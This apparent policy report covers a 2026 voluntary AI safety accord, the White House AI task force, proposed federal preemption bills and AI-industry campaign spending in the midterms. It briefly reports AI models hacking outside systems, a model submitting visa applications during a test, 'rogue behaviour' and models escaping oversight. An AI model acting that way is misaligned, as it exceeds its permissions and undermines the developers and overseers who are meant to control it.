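| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure that they don't hack systems in unintended ways | How good the controls must be | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can stop a release | Form the team by 31 December |
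| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who is qualified, and whether the public sees the results | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What happens if management disagrees | Aim to meet by 31 January |

"Alignment" here means how far a model does what its developer intends. Including it makes the accord broader than Trump's June order, which dealt only with hacking. The first layer also covers biological and chemical threats. Six companies and Trump, who had promised not to stifle AI, signed a document that treats a model's unintended behaviour as a risk.

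The accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, and no one is assigned to enforce them. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord could not give them the antitrust exemption that Amodei wanted, because only Congress can change antitrust law. Sharing information about audits is probably legally safe, but the companies could still be sued for agreeing to delay their models.

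That same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. That left the accord, which relies on the companies to comply voluntarily.

### The case for self-policing

Trump praised what he called "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution. Sacks, whom Basu describes as a Trump AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

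Developers know their systems better than any regulator, and they can change a test within days of finding a new danger. Congress might take years, and by then its rules could apply to models nobody uses any more. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, as Huang argued at the White House when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." A bank, for example, won't want software that might attack its suppliers.

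A public promise can also have legal consequences, even if it carries no penalty. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and state attorneys general have similar powers. A developer could face a lawsuit if it advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place. These powers are weaker than a safety law, because a company that quietly does a poor job may not have deceived anyone.

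In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, argues that self-regulation of AI can be effective. But he thinks safety and public trust will also require cooperation with the government and others with a stake in AI.

### The case against it

All the signatories of the 2026 accord except xAI had made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and Nvidia and seven others joined that September. The earlier promises included internal and external testing before release, protection against hackers and disloyal employees, and the sharing of information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

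O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the first seven companies' commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Three years later, the accord has the same gap. Several of the 2026 incidents happened while the companies were doing the testing they had promised, so it would be unfair to conclude that they simply broke their word. The tests themselves were unsafe, a problem the new accord addresses more directly by covering training as well as deployment. But nobody outside the companies could check the tests beforehand.

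OpenAI's history shows how the internal layers can fail. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord would give such a company a team to raise safety concerns and a board committee to hear them. Executives could still overrule the team, and the board may struggle to stop them. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week and most of the directors who had removed him left. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors he disagrees with.

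The four layers closely resemble the checks large companies use on their accounts, which involve managers, internal auditors, an outside firm and a committee of independent directors. That system relies on law. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from its other work for Enron than from the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring independent audit committees at listed companies, restricting what else auditors could sell to their clients, and creating a body to inspect the auditors. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

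The AI accord copies the layers without these protections. A developer chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one if it dislikes the findings. Auditors of frontier models also have no agreed standards, whereas an accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules. A clean report in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Hiring an auditor before the rules exist is still better than hiring none, since the auditor's questions may show which rules are needed.

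### What the companies had done by December

The accord had no timetable for two months. The companies agreed on the dates at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The list of companies names SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI.

The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice. A reporter can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, but had no clear way to check in October whether its controls were "robust". The commitments are still voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding".

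Most of the deadlines also concern preparations. A company can meet every December deadline by appointing a team, signing a contract with an auditor and announcing a plan. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised only to "aim" for a date for the board meeting. As of early December, the evidence of compliance therefore consisted of an agreed schedule, and no audit had been published to show whether the accord had made any model safer.

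### Jay Clayton's background

Trump said at the signing that he would soon name someone to lead White House AI policy, and that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced the smaller "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton.

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, in Trump's first term (Combs (2026), in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). He had been director of national intelligence for only a few months. Unlike Sacks, he did not come from venture capital, and he leads a government department with thousands of employees and access to secret information about foreign threats.

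Clayton's experience at the SEC may matter more than his intelligence post. He may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American finance already has one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to this private body, which writes rules, inspects its members and fines those who break them. The SEC supervises it and can overturn its penalties.

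A similar body for AI would fill several of the accord's gaps, because it could decide who is qualified to audit a model and could punish a developer that ignored the findings. But the financial body works because federal law makes brokers join. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body as soon as membership became expensive. Large members might also write standards that suited them, which is the regulatory capture Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking. To avoid both problems, Clayton would need Congress to make membership compulsory and give a public agency the power to reject bad rules.

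### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton has three vice chairs: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and two of Trump's appointees from Silicon Valley, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. In May, Michael was one of the officials who wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models, so a Silicon Valley background is not a reliable guide to what he and Kupor will recommend.

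Trump directed the task force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

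An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force responded, before its first formal meeting, by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

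Gold calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force can't fine a company unless Congress authorizes it, so the order relies on an unspecified threat. Developers had reason to take the threat seriously because the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June. California's safety law is more predictable on this point, since it defines which incidents a developer must report and to whom.

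The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael was to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of hacks, other security breaches and "jailbreaks", in which users get around a model's safeguards. According to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan cites, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

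The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST, the President's council of science advisers. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the council will study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

Sacks, who called the alarm over AI a panic, co-chairs that council, so the government has asked him to help assess how well people can control AI. The members Trump named in March also included Andreessen, along with Zuckerberg and Huang, who both signed the accord. The council may still produce a careful report, and it can consult outside experts.

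The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and the task force's 120 days end six weeks later. Few audits are likely to be complete by then, so Clayton may have to advise Trump on self-policing before anyone knows whether it works.

By early December the task force had told companies to report incidents, ordered a study and obtained the deadlines. It had not published its recommendations and apparently had not finished its reporting system. It had also lost Cairncross and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff it had first reported to.

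### Policy or personnel

Sacks, a part-time adviser with hundreds of AI investments, ran federal AI policy in 2025, and an intelligence chief with experience of regulation runs it now. Sacks had left the job in March, before the summer's incidents. He kept his seat on PCAST, which gives him a part in the task force's work.

Policy has changed more slowly, and some of the change came before Clayton. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos led to the June order on giving officials early access to models. The September accord went further by covering biological and chemical dangers and models that act against their developers' intentions. In October the administration demanded reports of rogue behaviour, although Trump had scrapped Biden's compulsory reporting rules.

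The administration's opposition to binding safety rules has barely changed. Sacks could welcome the accord because it left every important decision to the companies, as he had told them to do two weeks earlier. Officials can now accept that models sometimes escape control and still oppose a law by arguing that the companies should deal with the problem themselves. Clayton's appointment does not show that Trump has abandoned that position, though Clayton is better placed than Sacks was to tell him that it has failed.

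## Federal bills, campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Trump's December 2025 order let federal officials sue states and threaten their grants, but only Congress could override state AI laws outright. Supporters of preemption brought new proposals to Congress in 2026, while AI investors and companies spent tens of millions of dollars on that year's congressional elections. None of the proposals had become law by 3 November, when voters gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027.

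### The White House framework

The December order had called for a proposed federal law, and in March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework that combined child safety measures with preemption.

The combination addressed an objection that had helped defeat the moratorium in the Senate's 99–1 vote. Marsha Blackburn had been willing to let federal protections for children and privacy override state law once Congress had passed them, and the framework offered Republicans like her something close to that bargain. It also let members of Congress vote to protect children in the same bill that removed state laws about unrelated dangers. Trump's order had directed the drafters to spare state child safety laws, but it did not protect laws like California's SB 53.

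Some Republicans were not persuaded and signed a letter against overriding the states, as Republican governors had done in 2025.

The four-page framework had no legal force and left most of the difficult drafting to Congress. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law based on it.

### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed attempt at a federal law was bipartisan. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on early access to models, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to get comments before formally introducing a bill. The draft was 269 pages long, and two more members from each party joined Obernolte and Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

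For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use or deploy models. The draft is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which would have lasted ten years and also covered most uses of AI.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft would also replace the state rules with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. The frameworks would use the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's law and explain how a developer handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight.

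A developer that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day, or $30 million for a thirty-day violation. New York, by contrast, limits the penalty for a first violation to $1 million. Obernolte and Trahan evidently wanted preemption without dismissing catastrophic risk.

Suppose a San Francisco company trains a chatbot that a Salt Lake City bank uses to answer customers. California's AB 2013 requires the developer to post a summary of its training data. That law regulates development, and Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would preempt it, so the company could stop posting summaries for three years. Utah's requirement that businesses tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI regulates use, so the bank would still have to tell its customers, and Utah could fine it if it didn't.

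| State law | What it requires | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Developers publish summaries of their training data | Blocked for three years |
| California's SB 942 | Measures that include watermarks for AI-generated content | Partly blocked |
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, independent audits | Replaced by federal rules, which state attorneys general could enforce |
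| Utah's disclosure rule | Businesses tell consumers that they are using generative AI | Left in force |

Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws as "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call noted that the bill made no such distinction. New York could enforce the rules Congress wrote but could not strengthen them until the preemption expired.

Other laws are harder to classify. A state might require chatbots for teenagers to refuse to explain methods of suicide. The law would regulate how a product is used, but the developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. Cases like this are a good reason to take seriously the critics' fear that the preemption would reach further than its wording suggested.

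### Why safety groups opposed a safety bill

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed it. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override of state laws a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose it. Labour unions and many Democrats also opposed the draft.

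The federal audits would be a smaller gain than the sponsors could claim, because the same few companies sell frontier models throughout the country and Illinois's audit law will already cover most of them once it takes effect in 2027. Safety groups would have given up the states' power to respond to new dangers for three years in return for rules that partly existed already. The sponsors could reply that three years is short, but AI could change a great deal in that time.

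Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act. Neither it nor the earlier draft had become law by early December. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the two sponsors will have to start again if theirs doesn't pass by early January.

In November, rival plans appeared in the House that would set a federal minimum, or floor, and let states keep stronger laws. The June draft would have set a ceiling on rules about development. If Congress gave developers a week to report a serious incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. A floor would preserve some of the patchwork of state laws that companies complain about, but a company could often follow the strictest rule everywhere if the states' rules did not contradict one another. These plans had not passed by early December either.

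In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI. Reason reported in November that Casar was also seeking a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither proposal has become law.

### Who paid for Leading the Future

The largest campaign for preemption took place outside Congress. In August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The network wanted light regulation and one national rulebook, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with Sacks's position.

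The organisers of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry had used to reward friends and punish critics in both parties. Leading the Future had one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each through their firm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. Those gifts make up about 93% of the $80.8 million disclosed, according to Citation Needed's tracker entry *Leading the Future*.

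The donors shared a wish to replace state laws with one federal rule, and a large financial interest in how governments regulate AI. They did not need to agree about the risk of catastrophe. Andreessen had long dismissed it, while Brockman signed the September safety accord.

The network's fundraising claims were higher than its disclosed total. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had begun 2026 with $70 million, according to NOTUS (2026). But Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which its lead committee filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows a balance of $39.3 million for that committee on 1 January. The larger figures included affiliated groups, among them Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The public therefore can't check how much of the difference Build American AI held.

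Some of the spending is also hard to trace. In May, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the election commission that Think Big and American Mission had hidden their suppliers behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that more than $30 million had passed through newly created Delaware corporations. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

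### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta concentrated on state elections, putting $65 million into two super PACs to help elect candidates it considered friendly to the technology industry, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The company said it was responding to a flood of burdensome state AI bills. The spending made sense as insurance because, if Congress didn't override state AI laws, Meta could still try to influence who wrote them.

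Meta was slow to spend the money. By late June it had spent $1.9 million, mostly through its smaller committees for races in Texas and Illinois, and its two largest committees were dormant, according to the website *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

Innovation Council Action, another pro-industry group, has directors from Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, but this doesn't show that Sacks chose the group's targets.

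### The groups Anthropic helped fund

Supporters of AI regulation built their own network, Public First, to counter Leading the Future. Carson leads its super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values. Carson was campaigning against the Great American AI Act while helping to run a political operation that received money from an AI company.

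Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said the gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic's corporate money therefore did not pay for the advertisements in congressional races.

The restriction has less effect than it appears to, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for educational work can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. In one quarter, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy. A spokesman did not answer when Transformer asked what share of the group's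 funds could go to elections, according to *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

Anthropic's staff could give their own money without this restriction. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and a database kept by Transformer lists $3.15 million in employee donations to the network's lead super PAC. To that extent, Sacks was right to suspect that Anthropic was using politics to shape regulation, though his own allies were doing the same on a similar scale. Leading the Future's committees spent a little under half of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races.

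### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary. The network paid to attack almost no other candidate in the country and spent the rest of its money supporting candidates.

Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf, nearly twice as much. Together the two networks put about 29% of the year's AI super PAC money into this primary. Estimates of this spending vary with the date and the groups included. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million, and Fortune (2026) gave $27 million. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

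Bores finished second to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Leading the Future had kept Bores, who wrote a frontier safety law, out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

The attack may not have caused Bores's defeat, because his allies outspent his opponents and voters could choose a similar candidate. Its main purpose was probably to warn other legislators. A politician who saw $8 million spent against Bores might hesitate to sponsor a safety bill, whatever the reason he lost. But the fight also publicised his cause. Bores told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

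The networks attracted less attention in other primaries. AI-linked super PACs spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The PACs' names gave little hint of who funded them. One of them, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a former lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, who then won his nomination.

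### What the money bought in November

The networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

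A donor who spends money on candidates who will win anyway earns goodwill from future members of Congress and can advertise a high success rate, but this is a poor way to change who gets elected.

The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees spent about $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Most of the results below come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

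| Race | Candidate | AI network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Alex Bores | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against; Public First: about $15 million for | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future: $590,000 for | Conceded |
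| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future: $260,000 for | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First: $857,000 for | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First: $274,000 for | Won |

Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had an interest in saying so, and the candidate it backed in Florida lost to one backed by Leading the Future. Most Republicans either network backed in close races lost, which suggests that party affiliation mattered more than their backers' views on AI.

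Cryptocurrency groups had the larger losses. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent about $250 million, and their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Roughly $170 million of the total came from crypto groups, including $64 million in a failed attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. The combined figures are therefore weak evidence of whether AI money in particular was wasted.

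Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to the journalist Casey Newton, Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections and got almost nothing for it. Musk's spending went far beyond AI.

### Whether AI decided the election

Democrats won the midterms by a wide margin. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They won Senate races in Texas and South Carolina, and in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

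Few analysts think AI was the main reason Democrats won the midterms. Newton, whose column is summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), put high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first, but considered discontent with the "AI accelerationism" pushed for in the White House another powerful factor. Hashim wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, and Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) observed that AI was rarely the headline issue.

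The clearest votes on AI were about data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers". A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) had found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area.

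Those respondents mostly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Someone who votes against a data center because it is noisy and uses a lot of electricity may have no opinion about superintelligence, so the ballot measures are weak evidence that the public fears a catastrophe. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll that found majority support for slowing AI is more relevant, but it didn't measure how much the issue mattered to people when they voted.

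Even so, the measures could slow AI more than any state safety law has. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Accelerationists had spent two years fighting rules on safety plans and incident reports. Local voters then threatened the supply of computing power, which developers need far more than relief from those rules.

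### What the result changes for preemption

Republicans will control neither chamber of Congress from January, so they will lose their easiest route to preempting state AI laws, which is to include preemption in a budget bill as they tried to in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, describes their plans to override these laws as upended.

Republicans keep their majorities until the new Congress begins in January. In early December, Congress had still not passed the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers were trying to attach limits on chip exports. But adding preemption of state AI laws to that bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to accept a weak deal a few weeks before they take over.

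A Democratic Congress could still pass some form of preemption. Three House Democrats put their names to the June draft, and companies may accept stricter federal rules in return for relief from state ones. Hashim expects a bill in early 2027 with tough safety standards, compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. He also thinks lawmakers will be less afraid of Leading the Future. This second prediction is safer, because ambitious politicians have much less reason to fear the network after its record in November.

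Any bill must also win sixty votes in the Senate to end debate and survive a possible veto by Trump. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach sixty. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need eleven Republican senators and, on Hashim's highest estimate of Democratic House seats, twenty-nine House Republicans. Trump's position still matters a great deal because it would be hard to get that many Republicans to vote against their own President. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong law because he hates losing and voters are more worried about AI, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

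If Congress and Trump can't agree, the state laws stay in force. This favours the states, because their defenders only have to block the bill that accelerationists need to pass. California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their frontier safety laws, and newly elected governors could sign more.

The Trump administration can also continue to sue states through the Justice Department, and the Federal Trade Commission can finish its policy statement against them. Democrats will be able to investigate those efforts, bargain over agencies' budgets and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue.

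Issuing subpoenas is easier than passing a law. Newton recalled that Congress debated social media for years after the 2016 election without passing meaningful regulation, and left much of the work to judges and juries. Democrats who campaigned against data centres may not agree on how to test a frontier model or how much power to take from the states in exchange.
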